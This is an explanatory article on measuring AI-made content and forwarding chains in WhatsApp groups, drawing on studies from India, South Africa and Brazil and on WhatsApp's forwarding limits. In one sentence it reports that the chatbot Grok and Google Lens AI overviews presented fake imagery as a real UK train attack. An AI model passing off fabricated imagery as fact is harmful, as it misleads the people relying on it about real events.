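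The label that WhatsApp has been testing in Channels doesn't carry over to private chats either. According to WABetaInfo's *WhatsApp is rolling out AI content label for channels on Android*, administrators can't remove the label once they add it, and some of them see a notice in the app that their country requires it. WhatsApp may also detect AI-made content in Channels and apply the label automatically. But the label is attached to the post, so a follower who saves the video and sends it to her family sends it without the label.

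## How much AI-made content circulates in private groups

There is no current measure of AI-made content in family chats. Outsiders cannot count the videos that relatives save from channels and send to each other. Researchers have counted AI-made items in messages from Indian villagers in 2023, described deepfakes in South African political groups in 2024, and tallied fact-checks and public posts in Brazil up to October 2026. None of this work covers ordinary family chats, and the results range from under 1% to 25%, mainly because they are percentages of different things.

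### Counting messages that outsiders can't read

The simplest way to measure AI-made content in group chats is to join open groups and export the messages, including replies. But families don't publish invitation links, so this method mostly reaches strangers who share an interest or support the same political party.

Tiplines receive only the messages that somebody doubts. The Deepfakes Analysis Unit runs a tipline in India for AI-made media. In a 2024 article for the World Economic Forum, the unit wrote that during that year's general election it saw fewer deepfakes and more videos with synthetic soundtracks, along with many cheapfakes, which are made without AI. People presumably sent in cheapfakes because they couldn't tell the difference. A tipline also can't measure what share of the messages its users receive is AI-made, because it doesn't see the ones they never send in.

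People can tell a survey how they behave in family groups, but they don't know how many AI-made videos they have received. Correio Braziliense (2025) reported a Brazilian survey in which about half of users said they avoided politics in the family group to prevent fights, and 52% said they were increasingly careful about what they said in such groups. Counts of AI-made videos are harder to get because people remember a convincing fake as a real event and may remember a strange but genuine video as a fake. Experiments that reduce people's WhatsApp use face the same problem when they ask participants which stories they have seen.

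Data donation comes closest to counting what ordinary people receive. In India, Indonesia and Colombia, Garimella and colleagues used a tool that blurred faces and picked out messages WhatsApp had marked "forwarded many times". People who knew the local context then sorted these messages by hand.

The method leaves out one-to-one chats and groups with fewer than six members, so a couple and their three children would not appear. Based on the shares Garimella and colleagues report, only about 40 of their 401 groups were family groups. The tool also collects only heavily forwarded messages. If the uncle saves the ship video from a public app and sends it as a new file, the tool would skip it because the new file has no forwarding label. Blurring protects the people in the pictures, but it probably also makes AI-made portraits harder to recognise.

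### Two thousand viral messages from Indian villages

The best-known count, Garimella's *Generative AI and Political Discourse*, uses messages donated by about 400 people in three villages, who belonged to more than 1,000 groups containing over a million pieces of content. Garimella examined by hand roughly 2,000 items that WhatsApp had marked "forwarded many times" between August and October 2023.

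Garimella found fewer than a dozen recognisably AI-made items, under 0.6% of those he examined. Most were images or videos. He found no AI-written text, but notes that such text is hard to recognise and that tools for writing Hindi were still immature.

Some of the items were plainly deceptive. People shared AI-made pictures of a grand railway station as photographs of the new one in Ayodhya, and someone made one of them into a video with music. Another image presented Prime Minister Narendra Modi's face as a natural phenomenon in Fiji. Other items weren't meant to fool anyone, such as a meme that mocked Gandhi's non-violence by showing him rushing peaceful music and cotton-spinning machines to Gaza. There was also an erotic video, an inspirational one, and one in which a muscular Hindu monk made hateful remarks about Muslims. The monk video was propaganda whether or not viewers thought the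 monk was real.

Garimella and Simon Chauchard presented the Indian findings in a 2024 comment in *Nature*, *How prevalent is AI misinformation?*, which put the AI-made share of viral messages at about 1%. The difference between 1% and 0.6% doesn't matter much, since either figure would change if the person checking had missed a handful of convincing fakes.

The 400 donors were a convenience sample, meaning people the team could easily recruit. Garimella argues that this matters less for viral content, because anything that spreads widely should turn up in his data. That is true of the very biggest items, since a random sample of 1,000 groups would almost certainly contain a fake that had reached one in every 100 groups. If the fake had reached one in 10,000, the chance would be only about 10%, yet in a hypothetical region with ten million groups it would still be in 1,000 of them. The donors'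 groups were also not a random sample, since people from three villages share many of the same contacts. The data are therefore good evidence that no AI-made fake dominated these villagers' chats, but weaker evidence about how many smaller ones circulated.

False messages were common in donated groups at the time, but few of them were made with AI. Garimella and colleagues rated 26% of the viral messages from a village in Jharkhand as misinformation in the summer of 2023, compared with 30.5% among the Indonesian students and 10.5% in Colombia the following year. If the misinformation rate among Garimella's 2,000 items was close to Jharkhand's, at most about one in fifty of the false items were made with AI.

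Garimella's explanation is that making content was never the difficult part. India's ruling party, the BJP, has spent more than a decade building a network of people who produce and distribute political messages on WhatsApp, and an easier way to make pictures adds little to that. Reports from the 2024 election campaign fit this view. The Thomson Reuters Foundation's *'Cheapfakes', not deepfakes, spread election lies in India* describes a video, shared by hundreds of social media users, in which the home minister, Amit Shah, appeared to promise an end to caste quotas. Somebody had made it from old footage with basic editing tools. The version on Context, the foundation's news site, described AI-driven deepfakes as "still rare on Indian social media".

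The 2023 figure is out of date. Garimella noted that the video of the monk took considerable effort, because its maker had to generate the picture, voice and music and then animate the face with a lip-syncing tool. By 2025 anyone could type a sentence and get a finished clip with sound. His argument about distribution may still hold for political parties, which already had plenty of material. It applies less well to the clip of the sinking ship, whose maker had no party network or old footage and could hardly have made it in 2023.

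### Five and a half million messages, and no count of AI

Nemani and Garimella's *Large-Scale Multimodal Content Analysis and Annotation with Vision-Language Models* describes a much larger collection of more than 5.5 million WhatsApp messages. They were donated by 3,127 people in 100 places across Uttar Pradesh, chosen to match the state's mix of ages, religions and castes. The donors belonged to 4,818 groups, including family groups, and the messages date from April to September 2024, a period that included the general election. WhatsApp had marked 55,936 of the messages, about 1%, as "forwarded many times".

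This 1% is the share of all messages that were viral, while the 1% in the *Nature* comment is the share of viral messages that were AI-made. If both held for the same set of messages, about one message in 10,000 would be both viral and AI-made. That estimate leaves out AI-made items that people forwarded only once or twice, which nobody has counted.

A study of text would most easily miss AI-made fakes in videos, which spread far more than text did. About 10% of the political videos were viral, compared with 1.1% of the political text messages. Among videos of violence, 24% were viral. An AI-made clip of an accident or a riot would thus belong to the kind of content that people in these groups already forwarded most. The only exceptions were sexual videos, which came largely from six very active groups, and a few poetry clips.

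Nemani and Garimella tested whether AI models could replace people in labelling messages as political, hateful, misleading and so on. Forty annotators from the same areas labelled 16,379 messages, with at least three people judging each one, and the researchers compared the models' answers with the majority vote. They did not label which items were AI-made.

They scored the models by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of a model's flags that are correct with the share of relevant messages it finds. The models scored 0.67 at recognising political content but only 0.26 at recognising misleading claims. A model would score 0.26 if, for example, it found half of the misleading messages and more than four in five of its flags were wrong. When the researchers trained classifiers on data rebalanced to contain more of the rare categories, the score for misleading claims rose to 0.54,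 which is still too low for a reliable count.

The human labels were also inconsistent, with agreement between annotators mostly between 0.3 and 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Some messages that the researchers considered obvious misinformation seemed ordinary to local annotators. The models also did better on viral messages than on the rest, so testing them only on viral content would overstate their reliability.

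Recognising AI-made pictures may be easier to automate than recognising false claims, because whether a picture is synthetic depends mostly on the picture, while whether a claim is misleading depends on local politics. The latest vision models already beat young adults at spotting AI-made portraits, but portraits in an experiment are cleaner than a clip that someone has compressed, cropped and set to music. OECD's *AI-Generated Political Deepfakes Spread Misinformation Ahead of Brazil's Election* (2026) summarises a study by the fact-checking agency Lupa and the Brazilian university FAAP in which detection tools frequently failed on viral political items. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* draws on fact-checks including one from November 2025, in which the chatbot Grok and Google Lens's AI overviews had presented fake imagery as the train attack at Huntingdon.

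### The dispute over South Africa

Gondwe (2025) reached a very different conclusion from Garimella's. In *AI-Driven Disinformation and Political Influence on WhatsApp in South Africa's 2024 Elections*, he calls deepfakes a major feature of false election content on WhatsApp in 2024 and describes groups as "saturated" with convincing AI-made material. Policy researchers who studied the same election mostly found that AI played a limited part.

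Gondwe's team of 15 research assistants collected 22,384 messages from 47 politically active groups between late February and the end of June 2024. They found the groups through public invitation links and personal referrals, and asked administrators for permission to observe the closed ones. The groups had between 24 and more than 1,000 members.

Three deepfakes stand out in his account. One showed Joe Biden threatening sanctions if the African National Congress won, another showed Donald Trump endorsing the new uMkhonto weSizwe (MK) party, and the third showed the rapper Eminem backing the Economic Freedom Fighters. Supporters greeted the Trump video as a diplomatic breakthrough. When members posted fact-checks, others often dismissed them as propaganda or foreign meddling.

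Gondwe does not report what share of the messages were AI-made. He classifies the false messages by their appeal, with 41% using fear, 32% using identity and 27% imitating journalism. The fear category could include a typed rumour about a currency crash as easily as a deepfake of Biden. Even if 200 of the 22,384 messages had contained deepfakes (a hypothetical number), that would have been less than 1%.

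Much of the disagreement over whether AI plays a major role comes from what "major" means. Three clips can dominate discussion in a party's groups in the week before a vote and still be a tiny fraction of the messages. AI's role therefore looks small when measured by volume, but not to someone watching supporters celebrate a fake endorsement.

The choice of groups widens the gap. Gondwe sought out political groups, which is reasonable for a study of election propaganda, whereas only about 10% of groups in the Uttar Pradesh collection were explicitly political. Garimella and colleagues found that caste-based and Hindu nationalist groups made up 13% of their Indian groups but supplied 40% of the viral messages. A count from the most partisan groups will therefore overstate what reaches the average person, and a family group is likely to be even less like Gondwe's sample.

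His tools could not have measured AI's share either. The team used MyFactChecker, an AI-based program that compares messages with databases of checked claims and classifies their emotional tone, and bilingual coders corrected its labels where necessary. The program can identify a deepfake that fact-checkers have already exposed, but it isn't designed to classify unfamiliar videos as synthetic or genuine, which such an estimate requires.

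Gondwe puts the reach of the Eminem video at up to 173,000, which he explains was the combined membership of several large groups. A WhatsApp group could hold 1,024 people at the time, so 173,000 members would fill at least 169 groups, more than three times as many as he studied. His figure of 158,000 for the Trump video adds group membership to views on outside platforms such as TikTok. He describes both numbers as upper bounds, and they give little indication of how many people saw the clips on WhatsApp.

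Neither side of the dispute measured family chats. Gondwe shows that AI-made propaganda was present and welcome in some partisan groups, which the Indian percentage alone would not have suggested. His evidence doesn't show that such propaganda was common across South African WhatsApp.

### What public platforms show

Researchers can see posts on public platforms more easily than messages in private groups. In December 2024, Meta reported that during that year's major elections, including those in India, South Africa and Brazil, AI-made items about elections, politics and social topics were less than 1% of the misinformation rated by its fact-checking partners. This is the company's own figure and covers only what fact-checkers rated, but it is close to the Indian result from private groups.

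Chiara Drolsbach and Nicolas Pröllochs (2025) compared AI-made misinformation with other kinds on X, using 91,452 misleading posts that users had flagged through Community Notes. In this system, volunteers write corrections, which X displays under a post when enough raters with differing views find them helpful. The AI-made posts were more often entertaining and cheerful, and were slightly less believable and less harmful than the others. They tended to come from smaller accounts but were still significantly more likely to go viral.

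Entertaining clips from unknown accounts resemble what relatives send one another, so the result makes it plausible that AI-made items do well in family chats too. But X's ranking software can show a small account's post to millions of people, and chats have no such software. The data also include only posts that a volunteer noticed and thought worth correcting with a Community Note. An AI-made kitten that misled nobody would be missing, though families probably share that kind of AI-made item most.

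### Brazil, from 2024 to the 2026 election

The most recent numbers, from Brazil, suggest that the Indian figure is badly out of date. Agência Brasil's *AI-created fake content in Brazil more than triples from 2024 to 2025* (2026) reports Lupa's annual review of its own fact-checks. AI-made items rose from 39 (4.6% of checks) in 2024 to 159 (25%) in 2025. These figures imply that Lupa's total checks fell from about 850 to about 640, so the share rose faster than the number.

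The content also changed. In 2024 people mainly used AI for scams, such as fake celebrity advertisements for fraudulent websites, and 33% of the AI-made items had an ideological slant. In 2025 almost 45% did. Together, these figures imply that political AI fakes rose from about 1.5% of all Lupa's checks to about 11%. Meta's count covered only political and social topics, and its "less than 1%" for 2024 is not far from Lupa's 1.5%, which suggests that the two counts disagree less than they seem to.

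Fact-checkers don't check a representative sample of what people receive. Lupa picks claims that seem widespread, harmful or interesting, and AI fakes of President Lula or the Supreme Court judge Alexandre de Moraes are all three. *AI accelerates misinformation, threatens democracies, survey warns* (Ferreira, 2026) describes Lupa's wider survey of 1,294 fact-checks in at least ten languages, which has the same limitation. Still, AI-made fakes almost certainly became more common, because a selection effect would have to grow very quickly to produce a fivefold rise in one year by itself.

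It is harder to say whether they became more common on WhatsApp. Lupa found that WhatsApp's part in spreading misinformation fell from almost 90% in 2024 to 46% in 2025. It attributes this to falsehoods spreading across more platforms, including the short-video apps Kwai and TikTok, and warns against concluding that WhatsApp has fewer of them. In another report, covered in July by Caniato (2026) in *Como o WhatsApp se tornou a linha central de transmissão*, Lupa says that WhatsApp helps rumours from other networks go viral and is harder to trace. Lupa may therefore record an AI-made video as a TikTok item after thousands of families have already seen it in their chats.

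Several teams also tracked AI-made content in the campaign for the October 2026 election. The study by Lupa and FAAP found at least 40 viral AI-made political videos and images between February and June. *Levantamento aponta uso indevido de IA em conteúdos políticos* (Jornal de Brasília, 2026) reports 413 AI-made political items on social networks between 1 January and 16 August. During the campaign, Lupa's VigIA monitoring project found 920 AI-made posts, 554 of them deepfakes (Jornal de Brasília, *Deepfakes dominam publicações com IA nas eleições, aponta Lupa*, 2026). *Deepfakes são maioria entre conteúdos de IA publicados antes das eleições* (Bezerra, 2026) dates the deepfakes to between 16 August and 28 September.

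| Source | Period | What the researchers examined | AI-made items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garimella | Aug–Oct 2023 | About 2,000 viral WhatsApp messages from Indian villagers | Fewer than 12 (under 0.6%) |
| Agência Brasil | 2024 | Lupa's fact-checks (about 850) | 39 (4.6%) |
| Agência Brasil | 2025 | Lupa's fact-checks (about 640) | 159 (25%) |
| OECD | Feb–June 2026 | Viral political items in Brazil | At least 40, no total |
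| Jornal de Brasília | Jan–mid-Aug 2026 | Political items on Brazilian social networks | 413, no total |
| Jornal de Brasília | Mid-Aug–Sept 2026 | Election posts in Brazil | 920, no total |

The 2026 rows average about two AI-made items a day before the campaign and 21 a day during it. Some of that increase must be real, because campaigns produce more political content of every kind. But the counts used different search methods, and more thorough searches find more items. None of the 2026 counts includes the total number of election posts, so it is unclear whether AI-made posts were one in ten or one in 10,000.

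Rules had limited effect even on public posts. Brazil bans deepfakes in election campaigns and requires labels on other AI-made election content, but only 371 of the 920 posts, about 40%, carried a label, according to Meio News' *Deepfakes circulam nas redes durante campanha eleitoral mesmo com proibição* (2026). iG's *Mesmo proibidos, deepfakes tomam conta das redes antes da eleição* (2026) attributes a large part of the posts to ordinary users. Motta's *Flávio e PL lideram uso político de deepfakes na pré-campanha, revela levantamento* (2026) reports that a monitoring group placed the presidential contender Flávio Bolsonaro and his party first in political use of deepfakes before the official campaign.

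Ordinary users may matter most for families, because people who post such clips publicly may also send them to relatives. But a Brazilian family that avoids politics to keep the peace may receive few of the 554 deepfakes and plenty of AI-made prayers, kittens and sinking ships, which an election monitor has no reason to count.

### What a count of family chats would take

Researchers could repeat the Uttar Pradesh collection today and label each item as AI-made or not. They would need to include groups of three to five people and messages without a forwarding label, and to record AI-made items that deceive no one, such as the toddlers on the Polar Express, separately from the fakes. Even then, families that refused to donate their chats might differ from those that agreed.

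Even then, rare items are difficult to count. If one in 1,000 messages in family chats were AI-made, coders who checked 16,379 messages, as many as the Indian annotators labelled, would have about 16 AI-made items to find. If they recognised all 16 but also wrongly flagged 1% of the genuine messages, they would report about 180 AI-made items, roughly eleven times the true number. In experiments, people make far more mistakes than that with portraits alone. The researchers could reduce the error by tracing each flagged item to its source, which is feasible for 180 items, though they would find no source for some of the videos.

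## How far a forwarded message travels

In a count of AI-made items, a video that stops at one family counts the same as one that reaches ten thousand. The sinking ship could have gone no further than the aunt's old school class, or three classmates could have forwarded it to dozens of other groups. WhatsApp doesn't show users or researchers where a forwarded message came from. Estimates of reach therefore depend on theories about networks and on one large reconstruction from India, which covers mostly big groups.

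### How a video gets out of the family

Granovetter's *The Strength of Weak Ties* (1973) explained why a rumour that people tell only to close friends seldom gets far. He defined the strength of a tie by the time two people spend together, the emotional intensity of their relationship, how much they confide in each other and the favours they exchange. The stronger the tie between two people, the more friends they tend to share. If a woman tells a rumour to all her close friends and they do the same, many people will hear it two or three times. If people also lose a little interest at each retelling, the rumour dies out within a few cliques.

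Ties between cliques are usually weak for the same reason. If the aunt is close to both the uncle and the niece, those two almost certainly know each other, so news can pass from the aunt to the uncle directly or through the niece. Granovetter calls a tie a bridge if it is the only route between two people, and argues that nearly all bridges are weak ties, such as those between colleagues or former classmates. He cites an analysis of 651 charts of who chose whom as a friend. In 90% of them, people had two close friends who were not friends with each other less often than chance would predict.

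If the relatives forward the ship video only to the cousins' group and the siblings' group, the same fourteen people see it again. When the aunt forwards it to her school class, it reaches people nobody else in the family knows. She belongs to both the family and class groups on WhatsApp, so she can reach the whole class with one forward and doesn't need to talk to any of them.

Nobre, Ferreira and Almeida (2021), in *A Hierarchical Network-Oriented Analysis of User Participation in Misinformation Spread on WhatsApp*, studied people who play this linking role in 155 open political groups in Brazil, over six weeks around the 2018 election. Each week, the ten people who posted the most misinformation accounted for between 8% and 26% of it. The ten changed a lot from week to week, but they often belonged to the same groups. Members of these groups were mostly political supporters who had joined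 through public links, so a family chat may have no equivalent of these ten people, but one member like the aunt is enough for a video to spread beyond it.

### When hearing it once is not enough

Granovetter's argument works best for things that spread on first contact. Centola and Macy (2007) call these simple contagions in *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties*. Their example is a football score, which people pass on after hearing it once. A complex contagion spreads only when people encounter it from two or more sources, as when someone joins a risky protest because several friends have joined. Hearing about the protest five times from the same friend would not have the same effect.

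Complex contagions need several ties between two groups, which Centola and Macy call wide bridges. If the aunt's classmates would believe the ship video only after getting it from two people, her forward wouldn't convince them unless another relative also knew some of them and sent it too. *Complex contagions* (2022), a later review, says that strong ties naturally form wide bridges because they cluster together. That would make families good at spreading claims that need confirmation but poor at spreading other messages.

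It isn't obvious which kind of contagion a fake video is. Centola and Macy mention rumours that spread on first hearing, but they also say that people may not believe gossip or a bizarre urban legend until others confirm it. Forwarding a video takes a couple of taps, so people may well do it after one viewing, though they might need to see the video again before believing it. If the aunt gets the ship video from her brother and then from a colleague, she may mistake the second copy for confirmation, although both come from the same clip.

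Later work has narrowed the conditions in which close-knit networks have the advantage. *Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions* (2018) argues that once people's decisions are slightly random, ties to distant people speed up even contagions that need reinforcement. *Diffusion of complex contagions is shaped by a trade-off between reach and reinforcement* (Wan, Riedl and Lazer, 2024) simulates people who adopt a behaviour with one probability after meeting a few adopters and a higher probability after meeting enough of them. It compares clustered networks, in which a person's contacts mostly know one another, with random ones.

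Suppose everyone has six contacts and three neighbouring people start sharing something. They reach 14 others at the first step in a random network but only six in a clustered one, although more of those six hear it from several people. Wan and colleagues found that the random network usually spread the behaviour as far or farther. Even under the conditions most favourable to clustering, clustered networks outperformed random ones by a margin of 5% in only 22% of the combinations of probabilities tested. If fakes follow this pattern, a family's close ties are more likely to keep a video within the family than to spread it widely.

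### Rebuilding chains from 5,953 groups

The Uttar Pradesh study by Liu and colleagues comes closest to measuring these chains in private chats. It covers 5.16 million donated messages from October 2023 to June 2024. About 3.6 million of them had a forwarding count of zero, and 74,037 had a count of five or more. Donors could supply messages only from groups they belonged to, so the researchers saw scattered parts of each chain and had to infer the rest.

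The researchers first matched copies of the same item across groups, using software that reduced each picture, video and text to a fingerprint that changes little when someone crops or re-encodes the file. They then recorded when each item first appeared in each group and dropped items that appeared in only one.

Next, they inferred the routes from the times. Their method assumes that a group probably got an item from another group that already had it, and that the likelihood of a given route falls exponentially as the time between the item's appearances in the two groups grows. Suppose the ship video appears in group A at nine o'clock, group B at eleven and group C at noon, and the likelihood falls by a factor of about 2.7 each hour. Group C is then about seven times as likely to have got the video from B as from A. The method also allows for people bringing in an item from outside, such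 as from a website.

Finally, they estimated the size of the whole chain. They assumed that their sample contained 2% of the groups that each item had reached, and looked for the tree that would best explain the fragments they had seen. Two numbers describe such a tree. The branching, b, is the number of new groups to which each group passes the item, and the depth, h, is the number of layers after the starting group. With b = 2 and h = 2, one group passes the item to two groups, which pass it to four more, making seven in all. The general formula is:

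groups reached = (b^(h+1) − 1)/(b − 1)

For misinformation, Liu and colleagues estimated an average b of 3.68 and h of 4.86. Raising 3.68 to the power of 5.86 gives about 2,070. Subtracting 1 and dividing by 2.68 gives about 770 groups. No real tree has 4.86 layers, so this is a rough figure for a typical item. The table applies the same formula to their other estimates, including those they made after assuming that they had seen 1% or 5% of the groups:

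| Type of message | b (2% seen) | h (2% seen) | Groups if 2% seen | Groups if 1% seen | Groups if 5% seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 3.68 | 4.86 | 770 | 1,570 | 310 |
| Hate speech | 3.78 | 4.89 | 910 | 1,860 | 360 |
| Propaganda | 3.82 | 4.92 | 990 | 2,010 | 390 |
| Viral ordinary messages | 3.47 | 4.77 | 530 | 1,080 | 210 |
| Unlabelled messages | 2.85 | 4.50 | 170 | 330 | 70 |

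Small differences in branching and depth produce large differences in reach because they multiply at every layer. Misinformation branches 29% more and travels 8% deeper than unlabelled messages, but reaches about four and a half times as many groups.

### What "five times" compares

Liu and colleagues report that harmful messages (misinformation, hate speech and propaganda combined) reach about five times as many people as normal messages. This fits the table, in which the three types reach between 4.5 and 5.8 times as many groups as unlabelled messages. But a fact-checker had labelled only items that WhatsApp had marked "forwarded many times", while the unlabelled messages were mostly ones that had not spread widely. Much of the fivefold gap therefore comes from comparing popular messages with all the others.

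A fairer comparison is with ordinary messages that people had also forwarded many times, such as greetings, adverts and religious pictures. Liu and colleagues say that harmful messages reach nearly twice as many people as these. In their table, propaganda reaches 1.9 times as many groups, but misinformation only about 1.5 times as many. Labelling may explain part of the misinformation figure, since a fact-checker is more likely to recognise a false story that has spread widely enough for someone to debunk it.

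Misinformation reaches 1.4 to 1.5 times as many groups as viral ordinary messages whether the sample is assumed to contain 1%, 2% or 5% of the groups. The totals, however, depend almost entirely on that assumption. Multiplying each misinformation total by its sampling rate gives about 15 groups every time, so the method in effect divides about 15 observed groups by the assumed rate. The researchers chose 2% because they had recruited about 1% of each village's people, most of whom shared about 90% of their groups, and because one donor's groups include many other villagers.

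### From groups to people

Multiplying 770 groups by the median group size of 104 gives 80,000, which is not a reliable estimate of how many people a typical false message reaches. A few very large groups can raise the average size well above the median. People also belong to several groups, so this method counts a villager who gets the same video in five of them five times. The more closely knit the village, the more people it counts repeatedly.

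Liu and colleagues avoided the problem with the median by simulating trees and giving each group a size drawn from the real distribution. Adding up those sizes still counts the villager five times. To test whether shared members affected their estimates of branching and depth, they linked groups that had a member in common and fitted the trees again. The estimates barely changed, which supports their estimate of the number of groups but doesn't show how many different people belong to them.

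Members of a group also don't necessarily watch the videos posted in it. Nobre and colleagues calculated that, each week, the groups in which misinformation appeared contained between 81% and 88% of the active users they monitored. Many of those users presumably scrolled past it, as Jenny did with the 5G warnings in her family group.

### How far the Indian estimates hold

The method wrongly assumes that every group was equally likely to be in the sample. If donors are chosen at random, a group of 500 people is about fifty times as likely to contain one as a group of ten. The sample therefore favours large groups, where viral messages are probably more common. The 2% figure applies at best to the villages that surveyors visited. A video that crossed the whole state would also have reached groups in thousands of other villages, where the survey could not have detected it, so the true totals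 for the most popular items could be much higher than the table shows.

Dropping items that appeared in only one sampled group has the opposite effect, making ordinary messages seem to travel further than they do. If the sample contains 2% of groups, an item that reached ten groups has less than a 2% chance of appearing in two or more of the sampled ones, while an item that reached 170 has a chance of about 86%. The typical unlabelled message in the table reached 170 groups because the method seldom keeps messages that reached only a few. Even messages with a forwarding count of zero have an estimate of about 150 groups, far more than most holiday photos would reach. The estimates describe items that had already spread, so they would exclude the uncle's video if it had stopped at the school class.

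Liu and colleagues tested their method on simulated chains of known shape. At the 2% rate, they estimated the depth of long-lasting chains to within about 2%, but overestimated the depth of short-lived ones by 23%. The simulated networks connected groups at random, without the overlapping cliques that Granovetter describes. The simulated trees, with a branching of about 2 and a depth of 6 to 10, were also thinner and deeper than the Indian ones. The test shows that the approach can work, but not how accurate it is for the trees in the table.

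The researchers didn't separate AI-made items from other messages. If the share matched that in the viral messages Garimella examined in 2023, about a dozen of the 2,019 items would have been AI-made, too few for a reliable tree. The misinformation estimate therefore mostly reflects cheapfakes and false text, and applying it to AI-made video means assuming that people forward both in the same way.

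In a tree with a branching factor of 3.68, about 73% of the groups are in the last layer and don't pass the item on. Family chats may mostly be like these, receiving videos from large groups and forwarding few, but the data don't describe families and so can't confirm this.

### Video and the starter's age

Liu and colleagues found that video, the hardest format to fake before AI generators improved, gave messages only a small advantage over text in how far they spread. After they controlled for content type and forwarding count, being a video rather than text added 0.045 to a message's branching and 0.019 to its depth. Being misinformation added 0.33 to branching and 0.14 to depth. Compared with an ordinary text message that nobody has forwarded, a video would reach about 9% more groups and a misinformation message about 80% more.

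The controls may hide part of video's effect, though. If people forward videos more often, controlling for the forwarding count removes some of that advantage. Without controls, the average video has a branching of 3.06 and a depth of 4.59, which gives about 250 groups, compared with about 165 for text. Nearly nine-tenths of the hate speech and propaganda was video, so it is hard to separate the effects of format and message on its larger reach. A reasonable reading is that a fake's reach depends more on its message than on whether it is a video.

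The age of the person who started a chain made no significant difference to how far it travelled. Based on the fitted trees, chains reached an estimated 155 groups when started by people under 25, 165 when started by those aged 25 to 34 and 135 when started by those over 35. These results don't support the idea that older relatives start the chains that travel furthest, but they are a weak test of it. The oldest category began at 35, so it mixed young parents with grandparents. The sample also missed about 98% of groups, so the first person the researchers saw posting an item was seldom the person who had started the chain.

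### Chains on public platforms

Researchers can follow reposts much more directly on a public platform. Liu and colleagues cite two Twitter results that resemble their own. Vosoughi, Roy and Aral found in 2018 that false news spread faster, deeper and more broadly than true news, and Maarouf, Pröllochs and Feuerriegel found in 2024 that hateful posts produced cascades 3.5 times as large as normal ones. The WhatsApp figures aren't directly comparable, because they count groups that received an item, while a Twitter cascade counts people who reposted it.

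The Twitter pattern doesn't hold everywhere either. *From News Source Sharers to Post Viewers* (2024) cites a study of posts on X that users had fact-checked, in which misinformation got fewer reposts than true information. The choice of which false and true stories to compare may matter more than the platform. The comparison also matters in the Indian data, where misinformation's advantage shrank from 4.5 times to 1.5 times when researchers compared it with other viral messages.

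Forwarded messages on Telegram are partly traceable. A message forwarded between channels keeps a record of only the place it came from immediately before. *TeleScope* (2025), a dataset of Telegram messages, uses these records to work backwards from one channel to the next. Its chains can be shorter than the real ones because they end where the collected data end. A similar record on WhatsApp would make the Indian guesswork about times unnecessary, but it would also let strangers see which groups a family belonged to.

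### From feeds to chats and back

Nobre and colleagues warn that finding the same item in two groups doesn't prove that one passed it to the other, because two people may have come across it independently outside WhatsApp. For example, ten people could see the ship on a public video app and each send it to a different family. The cascade model treats a message as moving from group to group, so these ten families would look like a chain in the data if their timestamps were close together.

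Television news stories also circulate in private chats. Nemani and Garimella collected 1,607 headlines from the YouTube uploads of five Indian prime-time news anchors and looked for the same stories in the donated messages. The matches were mostly clips, screenshots and other non-text items, and they were far more likely than other messages to be viral. This suggests that material with an existing public audience spreads well in groups, but it doesn't show that television caused the spread, since the anchors and the chats may both have covered what people were talking about.

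False images may spread from WhatsApp groups to the web, as well as from the web to groups, more often than ordinary images do. Researchers searched the web for images shared in open political WhatsApp groups during Brazil's 2018 election campaign. They found that 95% of the ordinary images had appeared on the web first. Of the 85 images that fact-checkers had found false, 45% had appeared on the web first, 35% in the groups first and 20% in both on the same day. Some fakes probably did start in the groups, but the researchers dated web pages by when Google had indexed them. For a fake that began on WhatsApp, the first page Google found may have been the fact-check.

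Some videos do not spread from one platform to another. Hale, Belisario and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Misinformation Claims During the 2022 Brazilian General Election*, compared videos that people had sent to fact-checkers on WhatsApp with videos from the short-video app Kwai. They grouped videos that looked alike. Of the 320 groups with at least ten copies, about 50% contained only WhatsApp videos and 32% only Kwai videos.

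This is weaker evidence that videos stay within one app than it looks, because both samples were small parts of what circulated. Hale and colleagues also compared videos sent to three fact-checkers' tiplines with videos sent to a chatbot run by Brazil's election authority. Only 18% appeared in both, although all the videos came through WhatsApp. Samples from different apps could therefore overlap very little even if videos constantly crossed between the apps. Kwai also stopped showing search results for some election terms during the study, which made its videos harder to collect.

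The clearest sign of movement in the Brazilian data is a false story that dead people had voted for Lula, which spread after the first round of voting and changed form between platforms. On WhatsApp it was a message of about 800 characters listing cities with more votes for him than inhabitants. On Twitter it was usually a single short sentence, though one tweet included screenshots of the WhatsApp messages. The story reached a fact-checking tipline at 00:48 on 4 October and appeared in the collected tweets 40 minutes later. That order doesn't prove that it began on WhatsApp, since the people who sent it to the tipline could have seen it anywhere.

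Software that matches near-identical files would miss this kind of movement, which AI could make more common. If someone sees the sinking ship on a feed and generates her own version for her groups, with local waters and voices, the new clip will appear in the data as the start of a separate short chain.

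## Forwarding limits and "forwarded" labels

WhatsApp has tried to slow chains of forwarded messages since 2018. It can't pick out the false ones, so it has made all forwarding take more effort by limiting how many chats a person can forward a message to at once. It also labels forwarded messages.

### From 256 chats to one

WhatsApp originally let people forward a message to 256 chats at once, according to *Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding?* (Melo, Vieira and colleagues, 2019). It first lowered this limit after rumours about child abductors, shared on the app in India, led to a series of mob lynchings. On 19 July 2018 India's government warned that it might sue the company, and the same day WhatsApp announced a trial of lower limits. In India, it limited forwarding to five chats at once and removed the quick forward button next to photos and videos. WhatsApp's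 *More changes to forwarding* (2018) doesn't give the limit for other countries, but Fortune (2018) reported that it was 20. WhatsApp began labelling forwarded messages as "Forwarded" at about the same time, according to Meyer (2019).

Before Brazil's presidential election that October, the computer scientist Fabrício Benevenuto, one of Melo's co-authors, and two others published an open letter in The New York Times asking WhatsApp to restrict forwarding further. *Misinformation Campaigns through WhatsApp and Telegram in Presidential Elections in Brazil* reports that WhatsApp suspended 100,000 Brazilian accounts two days later. In January 2019, WhatsApp extended its five-chat limit worldwide. Benevenuto told Poynter (2019) that no one knew whether WhatsApp had tested the limit of five. The company had tried it in India for six months, but announced only that the trial had "significantly reduced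 forwarded messages around the world".

Later in 2019 WhatsApp added the "forwarded many times" label, a double arrow on messages that are at least five forwards away from the original sender. On 7 April 2020 it limited forwarding of these messages to one chat at a time. Forwarding had increased sharply in the first weeks of the pandemic, and MacRumors (2020) linked the rule to hoaxes such as the claim that 5G networks had caused the outbreak.

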